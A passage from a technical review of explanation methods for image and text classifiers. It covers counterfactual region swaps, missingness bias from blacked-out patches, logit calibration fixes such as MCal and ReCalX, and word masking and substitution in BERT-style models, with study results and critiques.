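If a swap shows what separates two species, it should help people learn the difference. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 26 graduate students, who practised on nine photos of two species and then classified five more without help. When students made a mistake in practice, they saw the swapped regions, a Grad-CAM map or only a message that they were wrong. Test accuracy was 78.8% with swapped regions, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% with the message alone. The advantage of swaps was significant only at the 87% confidence level against the message and at 51% against Grad-CAM, so it could easily be due to chance. Delaney,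 Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) say in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that such a study needs more than 100 participants.

Wang and Vasconcelos noticed that students in this test could also learn from the rest of the photo, so in their own test they darkened everything outside the highlighted regions. Their method, SCOUT, finds these regions by combining a map for A, an inverted map for B and a map of the network's confidence, and needs no search. Students reached 95% accuracy with SCOUT's regions, 77% with the whole photo visible and 60% with random regions. This is better evidence that pointing to the right region helps, although it comes from a single pair of warbler species.

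Vandenhende and colleagues tested the methods with 25 paid participants and 155 pairs of species. Accuracy was 80.5% with matched swaps, 76.7% with the original swaps and 77.4% with SCOUT. No group saw whole photos, so the test doesn't show that any of the methods beats ordinary examples. Accuracy was 82.1%, 64.3% and 62.8%, respectively, on photos chosen because the matched swaps paired parts better there. Mismatched parts seem to confuse learners, though choosing the photos this way exaggerates the typical gap.

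All three experiments measure usefulness, not faithfulness. A region can help people distinguish two species even if the network relied on something else.

The smallest edit may not be the most natural explanation. Delaney and colleagues asked 42 students to correct handwritten digits that a network had misread. Even when told to change as little as possible, the students changed much more of the image than most automated methods did, and their corrected digits looked more like typical examples of the correct digit.

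### Explaining misclassifications with saliency partition

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, use swaps to explain why a network got an image wrong. Instead of trying every pair of cells, their method first scores the cells of the misclassified image:

1. Dim the grid around one cell and record how far the model's output falls. The cell itself drops to zero, its direct neighbours lose 46% of their value and its diagonal neighbours lose 21%. Repeat for every cell.
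2. Select the cell with the highest score.
3. Collect the highest-scoring cells from 20 correctly classified photos. Choose the one with the best total of similarity to the selected cell and log-probability of the correct class.
4. Make the swap, and repeat until the prediction is correct or the method has made 100 swaps.

The scores in step 1 are sliding-window scores computed inside the network, though the paper calls them approximate Shapley values. They can therefore miss evidence that appears in more than one place.

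The method then draws two maps. The first marks where the swaps lowered the network's activity, as evidence for the wrong class, and the second marks where they raised it, as evidence for the correct class. For a cactus wren that the network had misclassified as a roadrunner, the first map marked the head and the second marked the feet. The paper calls the regions in the first map "invariant", which is confusing because its formula selects regions that changed.

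Zhang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 500 images, using blur as the fill. The table gives their results on CUB, in percent. FG-CAM is a finer-grained method related to Grad-CAM, and CCE compares maps before and after an adversarial attack.

| Method | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 35.49 | 17.27 | 29.05 | 15.64 |
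| SCOUT | 33.78 | 13.01 | 31.26 | 13.12 |
| FG-CAM | 41.31 | 14.55 | 39.26 | 14.21 |
| CCE | 40.47 | 11.14 | 32.86 | 10.79 |
| Saliency partition | 43.02 | 10.27 | 34.25 | 9.89 |

Saliency partition has the best score in three of the four columns, but FG-CAM is clearly ahead on VGG16 insertion. On photos of dogs, SCOUT has a better deletion score with ResNet50, at 11.24 against 12.08. The new method also leads on the paper's own measure, but this measure explicitly rewards maps that cover a small area.

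It is unclear how much the dimming step contributes. Without it, the ResNet50 deletion score on CUB was 10.14. With it, the paper reports 10.27 in the main comparison but 9.27 in the test of that step, so dimming made the deletion score either slightly worse or clearly better. The insertion score improved from 41.71 to 43.02.

Insertion and deletion are also an odd choice for this method because they track the confidence in one class, so they test what supported A, not why the network predicted A rather than B. The number of swaps needed, or a teaching test, would be more relevant. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with the original swaps only on running time and memory. Their method took 5.2 seconds, compared with 6.7, and used half the memory.

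## Blacked-out patches, dropped tokens and missingness bias in image classifiers

Generated and borrowed fills are slow to make and introduce their own errors, so many explanation tools still paint hidden regions a flat colour. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how this affects image classifiers. Black patches pushed a standard network towards answers such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", whatever the photo showed. They called this missingness bias, and compared black patches with a cleaner method, in which the network processes only the visible patches.

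### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues took every fifth photo in ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They removed more and more patches and recorded how the predictions changed. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped them for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They removed patches in random order, most salient first and least salient first, using a ResNet-50 saliency map to rank the patches for both networks.

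With half the patches removed at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The ViT's predictions stayed spread about evenly across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as the photos are.

Skewed predictions on a half-masked image don't prove that the fill caused the skew, because the model has also lost half the picture. Stronger evidence is that the ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches, which tend to be background, were removed first. Jain and colleagues also compared each changed prediction with the original one using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new classes were largely unrelated to the old ones, while the ViT's remained related. For a photo of a flatworm, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff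 dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while the ViT predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the odder result that blacking out random patches lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient ones. They attribute this to the mask's pattern, since scattered black squares form a crossword-like pattern that a solid black area lacks. A rough count supports their explanation. Blacking out 98 of the 196 patches at random creates about 180 borders between a black patch and a visible one, while blacking out the left half of the photo creates 14.

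The bias also appeared with average or random colours as the fill, with superpixels instead of squares, and in other convolutional networks. It was weaker with very large patches, which fits the crossword explanation, and with blur, which removes less of the photo.

The main comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the ViT too, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the patches reduced the bias further. Part of the ViT's advantage therefore does not come from dropping patches.

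### Why a transformer can skip a patch

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. A 3×3 filter takes nine numbers at every position, so the network can't run on an image with a hole in it. The fill also affects the filter's output around the hole. For example, a filter might subtract the left cell's brightness from the right cell's. Where brightness is a uniform 0.6, it returns 0. Next to a black patch it returns 0.6 or −0.6, and later layers receive a strong edge that wasn't in the photo.

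A vision transformer starts by turning each patch into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. The later layers can process any number of tokens. In a self-attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weight of a token is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. If three patches score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dropping the third patch removes its contribution and raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, in the same ratio as before. If the third patch were blacked out instead, its token would stay in the set and still take a share of the weight.

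Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, get the same effect by giving hidden patches a large negative attention score, which makes their weights practically zero.

Token dropping has practical limits. It needs access to the network's internals, which RISE doesn't need. It also requires masks of only zeros and ones, so it can't use RISE's smoothed masks or the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi. If a mask covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could still respond to the shape of the gap.

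Convolutional networks can come close to skipping a patch. Balasubramanian and Feizi do this with layer masking, which needs no retraining. It carries the mask through the network along with the image and repeats three steps at each filtering layer:

1. Fill the hidden cells along the edge of the hole with the average of their visible neighbours, so that the filters don't respond to a sharp border.
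2. Apply the layer.
3. Mark an output cell as visible if at least one of the cells it came from was visible, and set the others to zero before the next layer.

With layer masking, the network's final average includes only the visible cells. A ResNet-50 with layer masking still classified more than 70% of ImageNet photos correctly with up to half of the patches removed at random. Transformers were still more robust, but layer masking gives users of convolutional networks an alternative to filling the removed patches with a colour.

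### LIME maps in eight colours

Missingness bias matters for explanations because methods such as LIME treat every change in the output as evidence about the hidden region. If the ResNet predicts "maze" whichever patches are black, its outputs give LIME's regression little information about which patches mattered to the original prediction.

Jain and colleagues tested this by making LIME maps of the same predictions, using 1,000 masks per map and eight fill colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the k highest-scoring patches from each map and computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. On the ResNet, maps made with different colours agreed little more than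 random maps did.

This is strong evidence that the colour matters, but the test used eight extreme colours and left out grey, which LIME users often choose. Some of the disagreement may also be sampling noise, since 1,000 masks aren't many for a regression with 196 weights. Comparing two maps made with the same colour but different masks would show how much of it is noise.

With dropped tokens, the ViT's maps agreed perfectly because no colour enters the calculation. This agreement is not evidence that the maps are right, since a method that always ranked patches from left to right would agree with itself just as well. Jain and colleagues found better evidence for the ViT's maps by removing the top-ranked patches. The ViT's predictions changed sooner with its own LIME map than with a random one, while the ResNet's changed about equally soon with either.

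The bias can also mislead someone with a simple question about one object. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet and a ViT to list the objects in MS COCO photos, then hid the people in 21,634 photos, leaving visible any area that overlapped another object. The ResNet's list of other objects changed more than the ViT's. A user who blacked out a surfer to test whether the network needs a person to recognise a surfboard could mistake an effect of the black pixels for evidence that it needs the person.

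### Retraining with half the patches removed

Black patches mislead the ResNet partly because it rarely saw any in training, so Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with a random half of the patches removed from the training images. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions until many more patches had been removed, and its LIME maps now beat random ones in the removal test. Retraining changed the ViT's behavior little.

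The idea came from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, who wanted to separate the loss of information from the effect of the fill. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with an average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% on intact photos to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on altered photos reached 63.53%. The altered photos therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, but the ordinary network couldn't use it.

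Hooker and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the retrained network isn't the one that needed explaining. It may have learned to use cues that the original ignores. For example, if the original recognises a bird only by its beak, a network trained with half the patches missing has to learn the wings and feet as well, because the beak is often hidden. A map of the new network would then highlight the whole bird, which is accurate for that network but wrong for the original. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four GPUs for each of the larger networks.

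Covert, Kim and Lee reduce the first problem much as Frye and colleagues did, by training a network to predict the original classifier's output for the whole image from a partly hidden version. The network is a fine-tuned copy of the original. If training succeeded perfectly, the copy would return the same average as an ideal conditional fill, so attributions based on it could also credit features that the original never uses.

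Covert, Kim and Lee also disagree with Jain and colleagues about whether transformers need such training. In their tests on ten ImageNet classes and on X-rays, transformers without fine-tuning worked well with up to about 25% of patches missing. With more missing, their predictions drifted from those for the full image, even when the network skipped the missing patches.

The two results are compatible. Jain and colleagues checked whether the most probable class changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee compared the full lists of probabilities, which can change a lot before the top class does. Explanations depend on the output's exact value, so Covert, Kim and Lee's stricter test is more relevant to them. Shapley values give every mask size the same total weight, so about three quarters of the weight goes to masks that hide more than 25% of the image.

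After fine-tuning, blacking out patches worked about as well as dropping them. The choice of fill matters much less once a network has learned to treat the fill as missing input.

### MCal and the outputs of a frozen model

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) argue in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that retraining is often unnecessary to correct missingness bias. In their example, a vision transformer that detects tumours in brain scans shifted towards predicting "healthy" as patches were blacked out, even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where tumours are most likely to be, so lost evidence can't be the whole cause. They also warn that someone could build a model that behaves differently on masked inputs to make masking-based explanations misleading.

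They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If p_k is the share of clean inputs that it assigns to class k, and q_k is the share of masked inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

Σ q_k · ln(q_k / p_k)

which is zero when the shares are equal. The unmodified brain-scan model scored 0.118. In a model with two classes, that would correspond to a shift from an even split to about 74% and 26%.

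Their method, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. The corrected logits are

R(z) = Wz + b

where z is the list of logits, W is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. To fit W and b, MCal runs the frozen model on many clean inputs and on masked copies of them. It then adjusts W and b so that the corrected output for each masked copy gives a high probability to the class that the model predicted for the clean version. The loss is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. This guarantees the best linear correction for the chosen loss and data, though the loss may still be the wrong one.

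The bias grows and changes as masking removes more features, so Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each masking level, 16 for images and 10 for text and tabular data. The table gives the average bias for an unmodified model and for three remedies. "Skipping" means masked attention for images and text, and built-in handling of missing values for tabular data.

| Data | Unmodified | Skipping | Retraining | MCal |
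|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (tissue images) | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
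| CTG (table) | 0.106 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest bias on every dataset except Brain MRI, where retraining does about 11 times better. That is impressive for a correction with so few parameters (20 for the four brain scan classes).

However, the comparison with retraining isn't quite even. MCal had a separate correction fitted to each masking level, while the retrained model was trained with half the features hidden and then tested at all levels. A single MCal correction for all levels typically did worse than retraining. On MedQA, the retrained model was also slightly more biased than the unmodified one, which suggests that the training went poorly.

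Jain and colleagues' remedy worked poorly on all three kinds of medical image. The "Skipping" column shows that a transformer that ignored the hidden patches was nearly as biased as one that received black patches, or more biased. The remedy's success with ImageNet photos may not carry over to tasks in which one class, such as "healthy", means that nothing unusual is visible.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, meaning that the logits still contain the right answer in a distorted form. Their results support this for medical data, but they didn't test MCal on the ImageNet networks whose predictions drift towards mazes. They acknowledge that overfitting is a risk when there are many classes, and with 1,000 classes, W and b would have 1,001,000 parameters.

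### Could the correction hide lost evidence?

MCal pushes the output for every masked input towards the clean prediction, even when the mask covers the only evidence for that prediction. If the corrected model still predicts "tumour" when the tumour is masked, an attribution map will give the tumour a low score.

The KL measure can't detect this, because it counts any shift in class shares as bias. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and a mask hides everything. The sensible prediction would then be "healthy" every time, but a model that predicted this would score ln(1/0.6) = 0.51, higher than any score in the table. A model could also score zero while getting many scans wrong, if its errors in each direction cancelled out.

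Whether MCal hides lost evidence depends on how the fill changes the logits. Suppose a model gives a single score, positive for "tumour" and negative for "healthy", and an unmasked scan containing a tumour scores 3. Black patches lower any score by 4, and hiding the tumour lowers it by another 4. Masking healthy tissue then gives −1, and masking the tumour gives −5. MCal can learn to add 4, which changes these scores to 3 and −1. Masking healthy tissue then no longer changes the prediction to "healthy", but masking the tumour still does, as it should.

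But if black patches push the score to −5 whatever else is visible, MCal has to treat the mask over healthy tissue and the mask over the tumour alike, because its only input is the score. If 80% of the masked scans with that score had "tumour" as their clean prediction, the best correction gives both masked scans an 80% chance of a tumour. A map would have marked the healthy tissue and the tumour as equally important before the correction, and it marks both as unimportant afterwards. No correction of the model's output can restore the difference between them, because the output didn't contain it.

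Random masks make false reassurance more likely. At low masking levels, most masks leave part of the tumour visible, so the fit mainly learns to change "healthy" predictions back to "tumour". The few masks that cover the whole tumour have little influence on the fit, even though they matter most to the attribution map.

MCal kept or improved accuracy at every masking level on the datasets that Sridhar and colleagues plotted, which shows that it recovers real information, though they acknowledge that it also copies the model's predictions on unmasked images, including the mistakes. On brain scans, removing the top-ranked features lowered the corrected model's confidence less than the original model's. They interpret this as robustness, but a correction that hid the loss of evidence would produce the same result. A more direct test would be to cover only the tumour in some scans and an equal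 area of healthy tissue in others, then check that the corrected probability falls only when the tumour is covered.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, warn that changing a model's outputs freely can distort the behaviour that the explanation is meant to describe. Their more cautious method, ReCalX, only divides all the logits by a number T, chosen separately for each of ten masking levels. This changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the classes. They fit T to the true labels so that, for example, predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

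ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error of a ResNet-50 with black patches from 0.418 to 0.013, and that of a ViT from 0.262 to 0.008. Choosing a single T from unmasked images raised the ViT's error to 0.306. On a dataset of electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three highest-ranked features and trained new models on the rest. The loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from corrected outputs and by 24% when it came from the original ones. This is useful evidence because the new models were never given masked inputs.

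This caution also prevents ReCalX from correcting a wrong answer. Suppose a masked photo gives "maze" a logit of 4 and "flatworm" a logit of 2, with no other classes. Setting T to 4 raises the probability of "flatworm" from 0.12 to 0.38, but no positive T can raise it above 0.5. MCal can change the model's answer, so it could put "flatworm" first.

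## Removing and replacing words in text classifiers

A text classifier can run on an incomplete input more easily than an image classifier, because a sentence with a word deleted is still a sequence of words, though it may no longer be normal English. Deletion is one of several ways to hide a word. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five of them on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used transformer language models, and concluded that explanations are hard to trust unless the classifier was trained on inputs containing the same fill.

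### Five ways to hide a word

BERT and RoBERTa split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The five methods are:

1. Cut the token out. The text gets shorter and the later tokens move forward.
2. Replace the token's embedding with zeros.
3. Replace the token with MASK, the symbol that marks the words to guess in BERT's pretraining.
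4. Block attention to the token, much as a vision transformer can skip a patch. The other tokens keep their positions.
5. Average over substitutes. A second language model proposes words for the gaps, and the classifier's output is averaged over ten completed versions of the text.

Only the last of these is a conditional fill.

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model on each of two datasets, using different random seeds. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how much accuracy fell.

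Blocking attention and inserting MASK reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, replacing tokens with zero embeddings left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than replacing them with MASK, and cutting tokens out left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention to them. Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend MASK or blocked attention for ordinary classifiers. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages its results over MASK, blocked attention and cutting tokens out instead of choosing one.

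The poor result for substitutes is less reliable than the others. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per text and took the majority prediction. Substitutes were too slow for that, so they used a single mask. With 80% of the tokens hidden, one mask reveals 20% of the text, while ten masks together reveal about 89%, so the majority predictions were based on far more evidence.

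Substitutes can also introduce evidence for a different label. If "great" replaces "dreadful" in "a dreadful film", "positive" is the correct label for the new sentence, but the test counts it as an error because it still uses the original label. MASK adds no such evidence. The drop in accuracy after substitution therefore reflects changes in meaning as well as how unusual the input is for the model.

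### What an unfamiliar symbol measures

The usual objection to unfamiliar fills, for text as for images, is that they mix the effect of losing information with the effect of the fill. Hase and colleagues consider this objection insufficient. They argue that if the aim is to explain one trained model, the cause of the drop is clear, since replacing the words changed the prediction, and that asking what the model would have done had the fill been familiar is asking about a different model.

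Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But the data doesn't determine how the model responds to a symbol that never appears in it, so that response depends heavily on the random seed and on the designer's choices, such as the model's architecture and training settings. They call explanations that rely on such symbols socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

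One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the MASK token, so every explanation compares the model's output for the word with the same number, its output for MASK. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If training with one random seed gives MASK a probability of 0.90, "excellent" scores 0.05. If another seed gives MASK 0.20, "excellent" scores 0.75. The two models could give the same output for every real word and still produce these different explanations.

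BERT learned to process MASK in pretraining, which may be why MASK did better than zero embeddings. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that pretraining usually hides only 12% or 15% of tokens, and that a model probably loses the ability to handle MASK when it is fine-tuned as a classifier.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how little a model's behaviour on real text constrains its behaviour on masked text. They wrapped a review classifier with a detector that recognises whether an input is a complete review, only its highlighted words, or the review without them. The wrapper leaves the classifier's output unchanged for complete reviews, but for the other two it sets the confidence to whatever improves the explanation's score. With highlights based on attention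 weights, this raised comprehensiveness (the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are removed) from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME's highlights without it.

Hsia and colleagues built this behaviour deliberately, so their result doesn't show how much explanations vary between ordinary random seeds. Hase and colleagues used ten seeds per model but compared accuracy and explanation scores. Checking whether explanations from two seeds highlight the same words would have tested their argument more directly.

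### Predictions that survive reduction to nonsense

Deleting words avoids adding unfamiliar symbols to the input, but models can respond strangely to what remains. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. When they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", a model answering from a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

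Such cases were common. A search for the shortest version that kept the model's prediction cut questions about paragraphs and questions about images to an average of 2.3 words each, and the second sentences of SNLI pairs to 1.5. When people saw the reduced questions about paragraphs, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100. They also found the reduced inputs hardly more sensible than random selections of words.

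Feng and colleagues shortened only the question, so the model still had the whole paragraph and may have picked the answer that the paragraph made most likely, rather than relying on "did". In another case, the first word they removed from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos", although the paragraph named two teams that practised in different places. A map that gives "Broncos" a low score is accurate here, because the model barely used the word. Feng and colleagues also attribute the fault to the model.

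The maps are less stable than the predictions. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least. Scores from hiding one word at a time describe the model's behaviour near the full sentence and can change completely when a few words are removed.

They also gave 150 reduced SNLI inputs to a network with a different architecture, which made the same prediction for 81.3% of them, when chance would give about a third. This complicates Hase and colleagues' argument about random seeds, because both networks must have learned much of this behaviour from the data. The result is still compatible with the argument, since the reduced inputs consisted of ordinary words that, unlike MASK, appeared in both networks' training data. But it suggests that the argument applies more strongly to unfamiliar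 symbols than to text with words removed.

### Training on partly hidden text

Hase and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Training, exposes the classifier to the fill during training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label and 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% of its tokens hidden. They pick the tokens at random because using real explanations instead could require up to a thousand times as many model runs.

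Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average. The change ranged from a negligible gain on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of 1.5 points on one about medical trials. Accuracy on partly hidden texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The choice of fill also hardly mattered anymore. With 80% of tokens hidden, blocked attention was only 2.23 points better than zero embeddings.

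Retraining the classifier produces a different model, an objection also raised against retraining image classifiers. Hase and colleagues avoid this objection by proposing that people deploy the retrained classifier, so that the explanation describes the model in use. Their method doesn't help explain a classifier that is already deployed.

Explanations often scored worse after Counterfactual Training. On SNLI, a random search through 1,000 subsets of words could find a few words that kept an ordinary BERT model as confident as it was with the full text. For the retrained model, the best subsets left confidence about 15 points lower. Hase and colleagues argue that the ordinary model's better score is misleading, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find subsets that push confidence to 0 or 1.

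Random search also did surprisingly well. In nine of ten comparisons, it found more sufficient sets of words than LIME did with the same number of model runs. Only Hase and colleagues' own Parallel Local Search, which starts from ten random subsets and keeps any change that improves the score, consistently beat it. Both searches have an advantage in these comparisons because they optimise the score used to judge them.

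A high-scoring explanation may also not be what the user wants. Hase and colleagues discuss De Cao and colleagues' example of a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search, and that anyone who wants to find the digits the model used should define what counts as used and search for that. This is reasonable, but they don't offer such a definition.

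Hase and colleagues argue that Counterfactual Training teaches the model to estimate the probability of the original label from the visible words, given that others are missing. This is their response to the concern that the labels can seem false. For example, if "not" is hidden in "the film was not good", the copy keeps the label "negative" although the visible words suggest "positive". Feng and colleagues instead fine-tuned their models to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs. The shortest reduced questions about paragraphs then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with no loss of accuracy. One reduced question changed from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?". Training for uncertainty on randomly shortened inputs did not have this benefit.

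Madsen and colleagues developed the approach further by masking anywhere from none to all of the tokens in half of each training batch. They also used a statistical test to check that masked test inputs were in-distribution, comparing the model's internal activations on them with those on masked validation texts. Across 16 datasets, masking-based explanation methods became consistently more faithful after this training. The faithfulness measure also relies on masking, which could favour these methods, but some gradient-based methods improved too.

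### Averaging over likely words

Substitutes offer a way to avoid unfamiliar inputs without retraining. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, hide one word, ask BERT how likely every possible word is in its place, and average the classifier's output over these words. If f(x) is the probability of the class for text x, the score of a word is

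log₂ odds(f(x)) − log₂ odds(Σ P(w | other words) · f(x with w))

where odds(q) = q/(1 − q) and the sum runs over the substitutes w. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, but ignoring those with a probability below 0.00001 leaves 791 on average and hardly changes the scores.

Their example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with BERT's padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, so the comma appears to contribute to the positive rating. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" would give 0.457, but BERT assigns that word a low probability there, so it has little weight in the average.

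On SST-2, input marginalization gave words that people had tagged as neutral an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding. It also did best in a deletion test that replaced the top-ranked words with BERT's suggestions. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for BERT's unknown-word symbol and 0.528 for padding.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced this result and showed that it depended on the fill used in the test. They added a simple method, deleting one word at a time, that Kim and colleagues had left out, and ran the deletion test with both fills. Lower scores are better in all of these comparisons.

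| Dataset and test | Input marginalization | Cutting out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test cuts words out | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, test cuts words out | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

e-SNLI is SNLI with human explanations added. Each method scores best when the test uses the same fill as the method, the same bias that Covert and colleagues found in their comparison.

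To avoid the bias, Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked words from SST-2 and trained new classifiers on the rest. Rankings from cutting words out did significantly better than rankings from replacing them in one of six comparisons (p = 0.037). Six tests will produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time, so there seems to be no real difference between the two methods. Rankings from cutting words out agreed better overall with the words people had highlighted, but this agreement doesn't measure faithfulness.

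One reason for the tie is that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on the three datasets tested, so the shortened texts had little strangeness for substitute words to remove.

### When the substitute is the hidden word

The other reason is a flaw in the method. When "hot" is hidden in a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT gives it a probability of 0.9997 because "air balloons" makes it obvious. Almost all of the average therefore comes from the original sentence, and "hot" scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. The same happens to "air" and "balloons" when each is hidden in turn. Image generators have a similar problem when they redraw a hidden object from a few visible slivers.

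BERT often restores the word that was hidden. It ranked the hidden word first 49% of the time on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. When it picks a different word, the replacement may still have a similar meaning. For "equipment" in one sentence, its next choices were "machinery" and "hardware". BERT could similarly replace "great" in a review with "good", which would leave the prediction unchanged and make "great" look unimportant.

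When BERT's top suggestion was the hidden word, BERT gave it an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues infer that such a word can't score more than about 0.19. This is true of the drop in probability, because the original output has 81% of the weight in the averaged output and only the other 19% can change. But the method scores words in log-odds, which magnify small drops from near certainty. If the classifier's output is 0.99 and every other substitute would reduce it to 0, the averaged output is 0.80 and the score is 4.6. Under the same assumptions, the score for "hot", which BERT was nearly certain of, is only 0.04. The flaw is therefore severe when BERT is nearly certain of the hidden word and milder when it finds the word merely likely.

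Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer and confirmed that these scores carry little information about the classifier. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero all three times. Across SST-2, the scores of 62% of words changed sign with input marginalization, compared with 71% when words were cut out.

Improving the language model that supplies the replacement words makes this problem worse. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They count this as an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. But BERT had also learned to expect these words in film reviews, which would lower their scores however the classifier used them.

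Counterfactual Training shares this weakness in principle. A model that has learned to predict the label from partly hidden text can itself infer "hot" from "air balloons", so hiding "hot" alone would change its output little. Whether that is a fault depends on what question the explanation is meant to answer, as in the dispute over conditional fills.

Substitutes seem more useful when a mask hides many words. LIME hides about half the words in a text, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points on the same three datasets, though some of that loss must come from missing information. Pham and colleagues filled LIME's gaps with BERT's top suggestions and again trained new classifiers without the top-ranked words. With 30% of words removed, accuracy fell to 70.8% using the modified LIME's ranking and 77.5% using the original's, so the modified version had found more of the useful words. Its rankings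 matched human highlights slightly less well than the original's.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) supports using generated substitutes. In its tests on models that generate text, different generators gave consistent evaluations of attribution methods, while simpler replacements did not. This consistency is useful, but generators trained on similar text could agree because they all restore the same predictable words.

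### LIME-LLM

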